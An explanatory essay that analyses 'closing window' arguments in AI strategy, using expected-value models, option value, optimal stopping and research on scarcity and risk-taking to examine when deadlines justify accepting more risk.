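# How belief in a closing window shapes risk taking in AI strategy

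## What a closing-window argument says

A closing-window argument is the claim that an opportunity will soon vanish or shrink, so people should accept more risk now than they otherwise would. Generals, investors and surgeons reason this way at times. The argument is unusually common in debates over artificial intelligence, where people who agree on little else use it: accelerationists, who want developers to build AI faster; officials and companies who want their country to stay ahead of a rival; and safety advocates, who fear that AI will do irreversible harm.

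Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Whether such a system would do what people want depends on alignment, the work of making AI systems honest, steerable and inclined to help the people they serve. Catastrophe risk is the chance that AI causes the death of a large part of humanity or the loss of human control over the future, whether through failed alignment or in some other way.

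Three claims from 2026 show some of the range of closing-window arguments. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, but that the chance to do so might not last long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Ajeya Cotra, who has directed grants for AI safety research, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there may be a "crunch time" of about a year, after AI takes over AI research and before it becomes uncontrollable, when people could still use AI to help make AI safe.

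### The premises

These claims have different subjects, and the people who make them would not all endorse one another's conclusions. Their skeleton is much the same, though:

1. Something valuable is open now and will close.
2. It will close at a roughly known time.
3. What the actor has left afterwards, the fallback, is much worse.
4. Going faster improves the chance of getting through in time.
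5. That improvement is worth the risk that haste adds.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the argument needs all of its premises. It compares expected values, where an expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project is worth 100 if it finishes before the window closes and 20 if it finishes late. Careful work has a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 60. Hurried work has a 90 per cent chance, so its expected value is 92. If hurrying also brings some chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing, hurried work still has the higher expected value as long as that chance is below about 35 per cent.

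That is a lot of risk to accept, and the acceptable level falls quickly when the premises weaken. With a fallback worth 80 instead of 20, the most risk worth taking is about 8 per cent. If the fallback stays at 20 but hurrying raises the chance of finishing in time only from 50 to 55 per cent, the limit is about 6 per cent. If the window never closes and delay does no other harm, careful work eventually achieves the full 100, so no added risk is worth taking. Someone can also accept every claim about the window and still reject the conclusion because they put the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent.

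The date is harder to handle. If nobody knows whether the window shuts in one year or in thirty, nobody knows whether careful work has a 50 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of finishing in time, and the calculation depended on that figure. It can use a rough spread of probabilities over dates instead of a single date, but it can't be done with neither. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, doubts that the critical periods for AI safety have edges. The post suggests they are more likely continuums, in which effort counts for more as a dangerous capability gets nearer, and that people may not know they are in one. Cotra's plan is stricter, requiring that people be able to notice the period coming and that it last something like six months or a year. She told 80,000 Hours that the plan would fail if AI went from a threshold of generality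 to superintelligence within days or weeks.

Different expectations about how fast AI will change society may also explain some of the hostility between the camps. As Cotra describes them, people who worry about catastrophe expect AI to overturn society in perhaps a week, a year or five years, and would like to stretch that to ten years. Reasonable accelerationists expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. One group wants to slow AI down and the other wants to speed it up partly because they expect such different speeds to begin with.

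It also matters what is supposed to go faster. Anthropic's paper mainly asks policymakers to act quickly on computer chips and on the copying of American models, which need not make any AI system more dangerous. Cotra wants safety work to go fast and hopes that AI development will pause just before the most dangerous stage, although her plan relies on AI systems whose alignment nobody has confirmed. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, going faster is itself dangerous, because launching a superintelligence sooner means launching it with less safety work done. When going faster adds no danger, a deadline is a reason to hurry but doesn't raise the question of how much risk to accept.

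### Three kinds of window

The simplest kind of window is a temporary chance to gain, such as a company's chance to raise money cheaply while investors are enthusiastic. A company that misses it forgoes the gain but ends up roughly where it began. That position may be quite tolerable, so anyone who argues for taking large risks has to explain why it isn't.

A period of advantage over a rival is different, because the fallback depends on what the rival does after catching up. The rival can also react before then. If the follower hurries because the leader does, the window closes sooner, and the leader may have taken on more danger without gaining time. A lead also doesn't usually end at one moment. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it falsely suggests a finish line, yet it also expects people to look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. On this account, the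 contest continues after a favourable chance to widen the lead has passed.

The remaining kind is a period in which one's actions have unusual influence. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defined the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by directly spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it for later. In his examples, the best use of a resource today is worth 1. If a person in the future has an even chance of finding a use worth 2, and otherwise finds one worth 0.5, the expected value of passing the resource on is 1.25, so one should pass it on. If the chance of the better use is only 10 per cent, the expected value falls to 0.65 and one should spend now. Greater knowledge in the future can also favour waiting, because a later person who is more likely to choose well will do more good with the same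 money.

Danger alone therefore does not make a period influential. MacAskill points out that if the risk of human extinction is high and will stay high forever, humanity cannot expect a long future, so there is no special reason to protect that future now. That reason also disappears if nobody can reduce the danger. He concludes that the present is quite unlikely to be the most influential time.

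Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that this conclusion depends on how MacAskill frames the claim. MacAskill takes the claim to be that we are among the most influential people in a civilisation that will go on to settle the stars. But anyone who knew that to be true would know that humanity survives, and would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction this century. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who named the "hinge of history", meant a time when survival is in doubt and lowering the risk is especially urgent. Mogensen seems right about this, and the objection matters here because safety advocates generally have Parfit's version in mind. But it doesn't remove the need for a comparison, since anyone who argues for acting now because now is when it counts must still explain why later will count for less.

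*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and argues that the earliest is not obviously the one to concentrate on. The usual case for doing so is that fewer people are preparing for that scenario and AI would be more likely to seize control in it. But a later date leaves more time for money, staff and understanding to grow. Forethought tentatively concludes that the answer depends on the resource. People who can do useful work against AI takeover immediately probably have the most effect if the critical period comes within a few years, while funders probably have more effect if it is closer to ten years away. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* likewise finds that some kinds of work are most valuable early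 and others late.

Belief in a late, influential period can even be a reason to move faster. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several objections to slowing AI, including the idea that safety work is probably most effective just before developers build the risky system. The best strategy might then be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, stop, and do the work there. So we can't infer from someone's belief that crunch time is precious whether they want to reach it sooner or later.

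### A steady cost of delay has no deadline

For humanity as a whole, Bostrom's comparison with surgery mostly describes a steady loss rather than a closing window. Roughly 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If a successful superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a ten-day delay would mean 1.7 million more deaths, and about as many whether it happened this year or five years from now. With a closing window, delay does no harm until the closing date, but missing that date by a single day can mean losing everything.

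Such a risk is usually described by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Bostrom's heart patient faces a small risk of death on any given day, but the risk accumulates. A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year comes to about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century. If the rate is constant, no particular day is the last on which acting makes sense. Each month, the patient weighs the risk of another month of illness against what waiting might bring, such as a more skilful surgeon. This comparison can still favour speed when the risk of delay is high, but a claim that it is "now or never" adds nothing to it.

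A ninety-year-old who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing does have a closing window, which closes when they die. Across the world's population, however, deaths occur at a nearly steady rate, so an argument about humanity as a whole has to be based on continuing losses instead of a single deadline.

Once a window has shut, further delay causes no more loss, whereas a steady loss from delay continues until somebody acts. The two can look alike beforehand if the closing date is unknown, because the window then also has a hazard rate, the chance that it shuts in a given month if it is still open.

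### How the belief leads to risk taking

Someone who comes to believe that time is short may take more risk for quite different reasons.

The belief can change the payoffs so that the riskier choice is the better one. Biologists illustrate this with a small bird in winter that needs, say, ten units of food by dusk to live through the night. One bush reliably yields six units, while another yields twelve a third of the time and otherwise nothing. The reliable bush gives more food on average, but a bird that chooses it is certain to die. Food here has a threshold payoff, a reward that comes only if one reaches a target. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) use the same idea to model human poverty in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*. In their model, people just above the level that covers basic needs should avoid gambles because they have much to lose, while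 people below it should take them because they have little to lose. They stress that both groups have the same taste for risk and differ only in what a win or a loss would mean for them.

*Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition* (Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment that produced this effect. The 18 participants made blocks of eight choices between a likelier, smaller prize and a less likely, larger one, and lost all the points from a block if they missed its target. The safer option usually had the higher expected value, and participants generally preferred it. As the number of points they still needed per remaining turn rose, they chose the riskier option more often, even after the researchers controlled for the value of the options. Their choices were fairly close to the best possible strategy and, if anything, too cautious.

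Alternatively, the belief can change a person's risk tolerance, meaning how much chance of loss they accept for a given gain. Someone who sees the same prizes and odds as before would then take a bet they used to refuse. This is hard to establish, because people who take more risks may simply see less danger. Weber and Milliman (1997) tried to separate the two in *Perceived Risk Attitudes*. Most of the investors they studied had the same preference for perceived risk in two series of decisions, and differences in their choices were associated with differences in how risky the options looked to them. Experiments on time pressure disagree about the direction of its effect. *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* reports that participants became more willing to gamble when they had little time to decide, while *Stochastic representation decision theory* describes an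 earlier experiment in which participants became less willing. Both experiments limited the time for making a choice, which is not quite the same as believing that an opportunity is about to disappear.

The belief can also impair judgement. *To Take a Risk or Not?* sets out a theory of scarcity in which people who feel short of something, including time, focus on the shortage and ignore other useful information, an effect known as tunnelling. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reviews research which found that people under time pressure also tend to decide faster and less accurately. In a dispute about AI, the ignored information might be that a decent fallback exists, or that a safety test gave a bad result.

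Changed payoffs, higher risk tolerance and clouded judgement can be difficult to tell apart from the outside. Suppose a company cuts the safety testing of a new model from six months to two because a competitor is close behind. If the payoffs drove the decision, the company should restore the testing when it learns that the competitor has been delayed by a year. If its risk tolerance has risen, its managers will give the same estimate of the danger as before but say that they can now accept it. If the deadline has clouded their judgement, the estimate may have fallen without any new evidence, or nobody may have made one since the schedule changed. Bostrom separates at least some of these effects by giving risk aversion its own term in his model, so a critic can accept his figures for lives and danger and still argue for greater risk aversion.

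## How a deadline changes the best choice

A deadline that makes a risk worth taking does so by changing the payoffs, and we can calculate by how much. Most of the methods for doing so predate concerns about AI. Economists developed some of them to decide when to build on land or open a factory, and mathematicians developed others to decide when to stop looking for a better offer. A deadline removes the option to wait, so the loss it causes depends first on how much that option was worth.

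### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an efficient policy would, in some important cases, restrict activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. The French economist Claude Henry published a related result the same year. Rauchs and Willinger explain in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996) that, under Henry's result, a rational person who expects to know more before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Their experimental subjects largely behaved as Henry predicted.

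Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the reasoning with land that its owner can preserve or develop, now or later. Development is permanent. Suppose the land is worth 50 if developed, while preserved land will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds. An owner who decides today gets 50 on average either way. An owner who preserves the land until its value is known will keep it if it is worth 100 and develop it if it isn't, for an average of 75. The extra 25 is the option value of waiting, which is what someone gains by delaying a choice they can't undo until they know more or can make it safer. This gain doesn't depend on disliking risk, because choosing after learning the land's value never gives a lower average than choosing beforehand.

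Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher restates their model with a factory. Suppose the factory costs 800 and earns 100 in its first year, then either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, the expected earnings are worth 1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of 300. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if yearly earnings turn out to be 150. It then has an even chance of making 850 or nothing, which averages 425 next year, or 386 in today's money. Since this is more than 300, the firm should wait even though building now is profitable.

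Fisher argued that the land model and the factory model measure the same thing. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. The land model measures the value of learning for someone who has waited, while the factory model measures the net value of waiting for someone who will learn. A delay can therefore teach people a lot and still leave them worse off than acting now, if the loss from waiting exceeds the value of what they learn. In the factory example, learning adds about 114 to the value of waiting a year, but waiting a year without learning would cost the firm about 27, so the net gain is only about 86 (386 minus 300).

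All of this assumes that people learn something by waiting. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary third element alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. But sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that Henry's effect can then disappear, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. AI developers make this kind of claim when they argue that only wide use reveals how a system fails. How much the claim supports an early launch depends on whether they could learn the same thing from a release small enough to withdraw.

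Waiting may reveal how dangerous AI is and also give engineers time to reduce the danger. But waiting can be irreversible too. A country that puts off cutting pollution avoids spending money on equipment it can't resell, but it adds pollution it may be unable to remove. A closing window creates the same difficulty. Acting and waiting can each cause a permanent loss, so a decision-maker can't choose between them just by trying to keep options open.

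### Adding the chance that the window closes

Suppose, in the factory example, that a competitor may take the only suitable site during the year. Waiting is then worth 386 multiplied by the chance that the site is still free. If the competitor has more than about a 22 per cent chance of taking it, waiting is worth less than 300 and the firm should build at once.

A dangerous technology needs two further quantities, the risk of catastrophe and the fallback. Let V be the value of the prize and F the value of the fallback, and let a catastrophe leave nothing. The probability of catastrophe is p₀ for someone who acts now and p₁ for someone who waits, with p₁ lower because of the work done in the meantime. The chance that the window closes during the wait is c. The expected values are then:

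Acting now: (1 − p₀)V

Waiting: (1 − c)(1 − p₁)V + cF

Waiting has two terms because the person who waits either gets to make the safer attempt or has to live with the fallback. So long as the safer attempt is worth more than the fallback, a little rearranging shows that waiting is better if

c < (p₀ − p₁)V / ((1 − p₁)V − F)

The numerator is the value of the added safety, and the denominator is how much someone who waits loses if the window closes.

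Suppose a prize is worth 100, with a 10 per cent risk of losing it by acting now and a 4 per cent risk after waiting. Acting now is worth 90, and a later attempt is worth 96 if the window stays open. If the fallback after closure is worth 60, waiting is better as long as the chance of closure is below 6 divided by 36, or 16.7 per cent. If the fallback is worth nothing, the threshold drops to 6 divided by 96, or 6.25 per cent. Two advisers could therefore agree on the prize, the risks and a 10 per cent chance of closure, yet reach different decisions because they value the fallback differently. The one who thinks it is worth 60 should wait, since waiting is worth 92.4. The one who thinks it is worth nothing should act now, since waiting is worth only 86.4.

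The highest chance of closure at which waiting is still better varies a great deal with the fallback and with how much safety the wait buys:

| Value of the fallback | Risk falls from 10% to 8% | Risk falls from 10% to 4% | Risk falls from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 6.25% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| 60 | 6.25% | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| 85 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 64.3% |

In this example, if the fallback is worth 90 or more, waiting is at least as good as rushing no matter how likely the window is to close, because someone who misses the window ends up no worse off than someone who rushed.

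When a rival may get there first, the value of the fallback depends on how much the actor values the rival's success and how likely the rival is to cause a catastrophe. If the rival's success would be worth 70 to the actor, a catastrophe would be worth zero, and the rival runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the fallback is worth 85 per cent of 70, or about 60. The fallback is worth zero to an actor who considers the rival's success as bad as a catastrophe, and less than zero to one who considers it worse. So people who seem to disagree about how much time remains may actually disagree about how bad it would be to come second.

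Under this rule, the size of the danger matters less than how fast it is falling. With no fallback, raising the risks to 30 per cent now and 24 per cent later moves the cut-off only from 6.25 to 7.9 per cent. If waiting doesn't reduce the danger, even a very high risk is no reason to wait and then go ahead, though it may be a reason never to go ahead. Someone who values the fallback at more than (1 − p₀)V, and doesn't expect the risk to fall, should let the window close.

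Real decisions usually involve asking repeatedly whether to wait a little longer, rather than choosing once between now and a single later date. Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent, safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk every six months, and the window has a 6 per cent chance of closing in each six months. The first half-year removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, the second about 1.9, and the third about 1.4. The expected loss from closure grows slightly over time, because the attempt that could be lost becomes safer and so more valuable. With no fallback, waiting the first half-year gains 2.5 points and loses about 5.6, so it is best to act immediately. If the fallback is worth 60 per cent as much as success, it is best to wait six months. If it is worth 85 per cent as much, it is best to wait two and a half years. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence is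 a related but far more detailed calculation.

### Standards fall as the date approaches

So far the prize has been fixed, but people often face a series of opportunities of varying quality and have to decide which to take. According to Gnedin (2026), in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, Arthur Cayley posed the first problem of this kind, about drawing lottery tickets from an urn, and Leo Moser later gave it its now-classic form. In *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, Katriel (2025) presents it as the problem of a seller who must sell an asset by a deadline. Offers come one at a time, and the seller can't return to an offer after refusing it. A seller who hasn't accepted an offer by the deadline has to take a "salvage value", which is another name for the fallback.

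Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the fallback is worth nothing. The lecture notes *Optimal Stopping*, which draw on a textbook by the mathematician Thomas Ferguson, find the best policy by working backwards. With one offer still to come, the seller should refuse anything below 0.5, because the last offer will be worth 0.5 on average. With two to come, the next offer has an even chance of beating 0.5, and it averages 0.75 if it does. Otherwise the seller moves on to the final offer, worth 0.5 on average. The new minimum is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.695 with three offers to come and about 0.86 with ten.

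The seller should therefore refuse an offer of 0.6 with three chances left but accept it with one left, without having become any more reckless. Similarly, with three months left before a dangerous system arrives, a safety team might reasonably adopt a plan it would have rejected with three years left.

However, someone who follows the policy seldom gets close to the deadline. Gnedin's results imply that, in a long series of offers, the seller stops on average about a third of the way through. The chance of still searching is one in four halfway through and one in a hundred with a tenth of the time left. People who are desperate at the last minute have either been unlucky or held out for too much earlier.

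As a deadline approaches, a seller should accept lower offers, and the drop is steeper when the fallback, meaning what the seller gets if the deadline passes, is worse. Katriel models offers as arriving at random times and derives an exact formula for the minimum acceptable offer. With a worthless fallback, the minimum is 0.67 when the seller expects four more offers, 0.33 when the seller expects one, and zero at the deadline. With a fallback of 0.9, it is 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90, so the deadline barely affects what the seller should accept. In both cases, the seller should never accept an offer worth less than the fallback. A nearby deadline can therefore justify a poor plan, but never one that is worse than missing the deadline.

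These policies assume that the seller knows when the deadline is. In an exercise in *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook, someone must assign a job before a deadline that is unknown until it arrives. The hazard rate is constant, meaning that the chance of the deadline arriving in the next moment, if it has not arrived already, is always the same. The best standard for accepting an offer then stays constant too. The expected time left is the same however long the person has waited, so an offer they were right to refuse in January is still worth refusing in June if the deadline has not arrived.

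Ferguson's *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1* gives the lowest offer worth accepting as (1 − √(1 − β²))/β, when offers fall between 0 and 1 and the fallback is worth nothing. Here β is the chance that the next offer comes before the deadline. If β is 0.8, a person can expect four more offers and should accept anything of at least 0.5. A person who knew that exactly four more were coming would hold out for 0.74. Not knowing the date does lower the standard here, but by a fixed amount from the outset, so it doesn't support the feeling that each passing month calls for a bolder choice.

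If a window is sure to close within ten years and is equally likely to close in any of them, the chance of closure rises from 10 per cent in the first year to 50 per cent in the ninth, given that it has stayed open until then. Standards should therefore fall over time. *Full information problem with random horizon* (Entwistle and Sofronov, 2025) works out stopping rules for uncertain closing dates, both with an upper limit, as here, and without one.

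The hazard can also fall over time, because each month that a window stays open is evidence that it is durable. Someone might think a window is equally likely to be fragile, with a 20 per cent chance of closing each month, or durable, with a 1 per cent chance. The overall chance that it closes in the first month is then 10.5 per cent. If it is still open after six months, the chance that it is fragile has fallen to about 22 per cent, and the chance that it closes in the next month has fallen to about 5 per cent. The earlier cut-off of 6.25 per cent lies between the two monthly figures, so this person should have acted at the start but should wait if the window is still open six months later. People who have announced an imminent deadline for several years in a row would have to explain why their estimate of the hazard has not fallen.

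### When a near miss is worth nothing

An actor who benefits only by reaching a fixed goal can have good reason to take a gamble that loses on average. In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Siegrist analyses red and black, a game in which a player bets at even stakes until she reaches her goal or runs out of money. Bold play means betting everything she has, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when the odds are against the player, no strategy gives her a better chance of reaching the goal than bold play.

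A player who has 50, needs 100 and wins each bet 45 per cent of the time has a 45 per cent chance of getting there if she bets everything at once. If she bets one unit at a time, her chance is about one in 23,000, because each bet loses money on average and a long run of small bets makes an overall loss close to certain.

When the odds favour the player, small bets are better than bold ones. With a 55 per cent chance of winning each bet, staking everything succeeds 55 per cent of the time, while betting one unit at a time succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But small bets take a long time, and if the casino will close after one more bet, this player also has to stake everything, which cuts the chance of success to 55 per cent. For games that don't favour the player, *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) extends the case for bold play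 to limited playing time, provided that each bet has at most an even chance of winning and pays no more than the stake.

In 1981 the biologist David Stephens applied similar logic to an animal that must eat enough before night, like the small bird described earlier. His result, known as the energy-budget rule, is that the animal should choose the steadier food source if average foraging will give it enough to survive, and the more variable one if it won't.

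A bird can feed at either of two places that each yield 90 units of food a day on average. Daily totals follow a bell curve at both, with a standard deviation of 5 at the steady place, where they usually fall between 85 and 95, and 20 at the variable one. A bird that needs 80 units survives 98 per cent of the time at the steady place and 69 per cent at the variable one. A bird that needs 100 survives 2 per cent of the time at the steady place and 31 per cent at the variable one. Even if the variable place's average dropped to 80, the needier bird should still prefer it, because its chance of survival there would be 16 per cent, compared with 2 per cent at the steady place.

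A deadline matters because it limits how much the steady source can still supply. With five hours of daylight left, a bird that is 10 units of food short and can reliably find 2.5 an hour has no reason to gamble. With three hours left, the steady source yields only 7.5 units, so the bird should gamble, even though neither its hunger nor the food on offer has changed. How closely animals and people follow this rule is an empirical question.

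The theory justifies very large risks, so it matters whether the threshold is real. A company might have two plans. The careful one gives it a 5 per cent chance of being first to some AI capability and a 95 per cent chance of being second. The reckless one gives it a 20 per cent chance of being first, a 50 per cent chance of being second and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. If being first is worth 100 and the other outcomes are worth nothing, the reckless plan has the higher expected value, at 20 against 5. If being second is worth 60, the careful plan is better, at 62 against 50. Anyone who relies on "winner takes all" therefore needs evidence that the runner-up would get almost nothing. That is doubtful as a general assumption, because businesses that came second in other technologies have often done well.

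### Second chances, slow projects and other people's losses

A closed window may open again, and the value of the fallback should include that possibility, which is easy to overlook. In the example with the 4 per cent risk, if missing the window is worth nothing in itself but leaves a 60 per cent chance of an equally good and equally safe opportunity later, the fallback is worth 60 per cent of 96, or 57.6. The highest tolerable chance of closure then rises from 6.25 per cent to 15.6 per cent. A long wait for the second opportunity would reduce its value.

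Acting now doesn't always get a project through in time either. Under the rule, a person who acts at once gets the prize unless a catastrophe occurs, but a project that takes three years can miss a two-year window however early it starts. If there is a 10 per cent chance of missing the window even after starting immediately, acting now is worth only 81 when there is no fallback. Waiting is then better up to a 15.6 per cent chance of closure. The case for haste depends on how much the delay adds to the chance of missing out, so quoting the whole chance overstates the case.

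The most serious difficulty is that V and F depend on whose gains and losses are counted. A company that will go bankrupt if a competitor beats it may have a fallback near zero. For the public, the fallback may be a similar product from the competitor a few months later, worth perhaps 95. At a 10 per cent chance of closure, the company does better to act now, which is worth 90 to it, than to wait, which is worth 86.4. For the public, acting now is also worth 90, but waiting is worth 95.9, so the public does better if the company waits. The hungry bird risks only its own life, which it would probably lose anyway, but the company also puts other people at risk, and its desperation is not evidence about their prospects.

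Scoring a catastrophe at zero also makes more sense for a gambler, who can lose only the stake, than for a society, because a catastrophe that kills people destroys what they already had. If it is scored at −500, acting now in the original example is worth 40 and the safer attempt is worth 76. Waiting is then better up to a 47 per cent chance that the window closes if there is no fallback, and at any chance if the fallback is worth 60. Someone who thinks that missing the window would itself be a disaster might score the fallback at −200, which lowers the limit to 13 per cent. Expected values can reflect how bad each side thinks the outcomes would be, but they add one person's gains to another's losses as if everybody had agreed to the bet.

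In environmental economics, *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds that private investors who don't bear all the costs choose a larger investment than is best for society. It also concludes that an authority that can control the timing of an oversized investment, but not its size, should delay it until environmental costs have fallen further than they would need to for an investment of the right size. A government that could delay an AI launch but had little control over its scale would have a similar reason to wait longer than the developer would choose.

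## What scarcity, time pressure and falling behind do to risk taking

Researchers have tested for decades whether birds and people gamble when calculations show they should, though seldom with a closing window in mind. Most of their experiments look at a shortage of resources such as food or money, a shortage of time, or a poor position in a contest. An AI company that was low on cash, with a year to go and a rival ahead, would face all three at once. But a result about hunger may not hold for deadlines, and many of the best-known findings concern attention, borrowing or test scores rather than risk taking.

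### Hungry animals

Under the energy-budget rule, an animal should gamble on food only if it would otherwise starve. The early evidence for this rule came from juncos, small North American birds. In 1980 the biologist Thomas Caraco and colleagues let juncos choose between a fixed number of seeds and a varying number with the same average, and the birds' preference depended on how well fed they could expect to be. In a later experiment by Caraco's group, juncos preferred the fixed reward at 19°C but the variable one at 1°C, when keeping warm takes far more energy.

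Few later experiments supported the rule so clearly. It should apply equally when the uncertainty is about how long the animal waits for food or how hard it works for each item, but by 1997 nobody had observed the predicted switch in those cases. By 2013 most published experiments of any kind had failed to find it, even though journals probably favoured positive results, and the proportion of failures was rising.

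One explanation is that the theory assumes a bird knows the odds at each feeding place, whereas a bird in a laboratory has to learn them by trial and error. Animals also judge large quantities less precisely than small ones (Weber's law). A bird that remembers two seeds more precisely than ten will tend to recall a source that sometimes gives two and sometimes ten as giving less than its true average, and so avoid it whether or not it is hungry.

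*On the origin of risk sensitivity* (2015) argues that the rule need hold only when an animal's expected reserves are close to the survival threshold, because choosing well makes little difference to evolutionary success elsewhere. This narrower version fits the experiments better, including some that had counted against the original. It is also harder to refute, because unless experimenters work out the threshold beforehand, anyone can explain a failed experiment by saying the animal was too far from it. The starving bird therefore clearly illustrates why gambling can make sense, but it is rather weak evidence that creatures under pressure do gamble.

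### People who are short of money

Human poverty is a more direct comparison. De Courson and colleagues tested their threshold model in Britain and France and found that poverty was associated with both avoiding risk and taking it. This doesn't show that poverty is the cause, since a taste for gambling can also make people poor.

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 3,821 Americans with household incomes below $40,000 to take a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. In the first of two studies, each person chose one of six lotteries. The safest paid $28 for certain, and the riskiest gave an even chance of $72 or nothing. About one in ten participants was actually paid according to their choice. The second study used an investment task instead.

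People took about the same risks before payday as after it. In the first study, about 30 per cent of the people meant to answer before payday didn't start until afterwards, which somewhat weakened the comparison. In the second, about 98 per cent answered on time. People were keener to have money immediately before payday than after it, but they were no keener to put off work, which suggests that they were short of cash rather than more impatient.

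In *Temporal Instability of Risk Preference among the Poor*, Akesaka, Eibich and colleagues (2023) found, by contrast, that poor Americans who relied heavily on social security became more willing to take risks before their payments arrived. They found similar evidence among elderly people in Japan. They think worsening mental health and a sense of being worse off than others contributed more than any decline in thinking ability. This is some of the better evidence that a shortage can change risk tolerance itself. The results may differ partly because of who took part, since people who live mainly on a single regular payment probably feel its absence more than low-income people in general.

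Payday studies are also an odd guide to closing windows. People who are short of money just before payday have good reason to wait because they know roughly when the shortage will end, but people who believe a window is closing expect things to get worse.

### Borrowing, attention and the replication record

The most influential research on scarcity did not measure risk taking. Much of the experimental support for tunnelling, the neglect of everything except the shortage, came from five small experiments published in 2012. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir later repeated them with far more people in *An exercise in self-replication*.

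In each experiment, participants played a game with either a small budget or a large one. In a slingshot game, for example, "poor" players had three shots per level and "rich" players had fifteen. Poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot. Some players could also borrow shots from later levels, losing two future shots for each one borrowed. Poor players borrowed about 24 per cent of their budget, and rich players about 2 per cent. Poor players who could borrow finished with lower scores than those who couldn't.

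Borrowing on those terms is usually a mistake but not a gamble, because the players knew exactly what they would give up for each extra shot. So the experiment can show that scarcity leads people to sacrifice the future, but not that it makes them more willing to accept a chance of disaster.

The first result to fail replication was a separate one about mental fatigue. In the original experiment, players who had few guesses in a word game later did worse on a test of attention, supposedly because they had concentrated harder on the game. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) reran 21 experiments from the two journals, and this was one of those that failed to replicate. When Shah and colleagues repeated all five of their experiments, with roughly 900 to 1,500 participants in each, players with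 few guesses did slightly better on the attention test.

Of the 13 findings in the original paper, nine replicated, two had effects in the same direction but much weaker, and two did not replicate. The overborrowing result was the most robust. In the new slingshot game, poor players borrowed 20 per cent of their budget and rich players 3 per cent. Poor players again aimed for longer and got more out of each shot.

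The evidence that concentration causes the neglect, which matters most for claims about clouded judgement, replicated much less well. In the original slingshot game, poor players who spent longer aiming also borrowed more, with a correlation of 0.34. In the repetition the correlation was −0.007. Another experiment gave some quiz players a preview of the next question, expecting poor players to be too absorbed to use it. The original data fitted that expectation, but in the larger sample the previews made no clear difference to either group. Shah and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, and they point to eye-tracking research that measures attention more directly. For now, these experiments provide little support for the claim that a deadline has made an AI company overlook warning signs, so anyone who makes that claim needs evidence from the company itself.

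For *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (2021), O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues reran 20 studies online. They took the studies from papers that cited the 2012 experiments and used samples two and a half times the original size. Only four gave a statistically significant result. The effect was smaller than the original in 80 per cent of the studies and went in the opposite direction in 30 per cent.

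That tally needs some adjustment. In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that two of the 20 effects were originally null results, so finding a null result again was not a failure to replicate. They also withdrew and reran one replication because its materials differed from the original's. Shah and other scarcity researchers had pointed out errors in the analysis of two more studies, but fixing them barely changed the estimates.

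In three of the four successful replications, researchers first made participants feel short of money and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision. One of these concerned how much people borrowed, according to FORRT's *Effects of Perceived Scarcity on Financial Decision Making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Feeling poor may well change how people handle money, but there is much less evidence for the wider claims about a "scarcity mindset" that affects thought in general. O'Donnell and colleagues noted that real scarcity may have stronger effects than a few minutes of imagining it.

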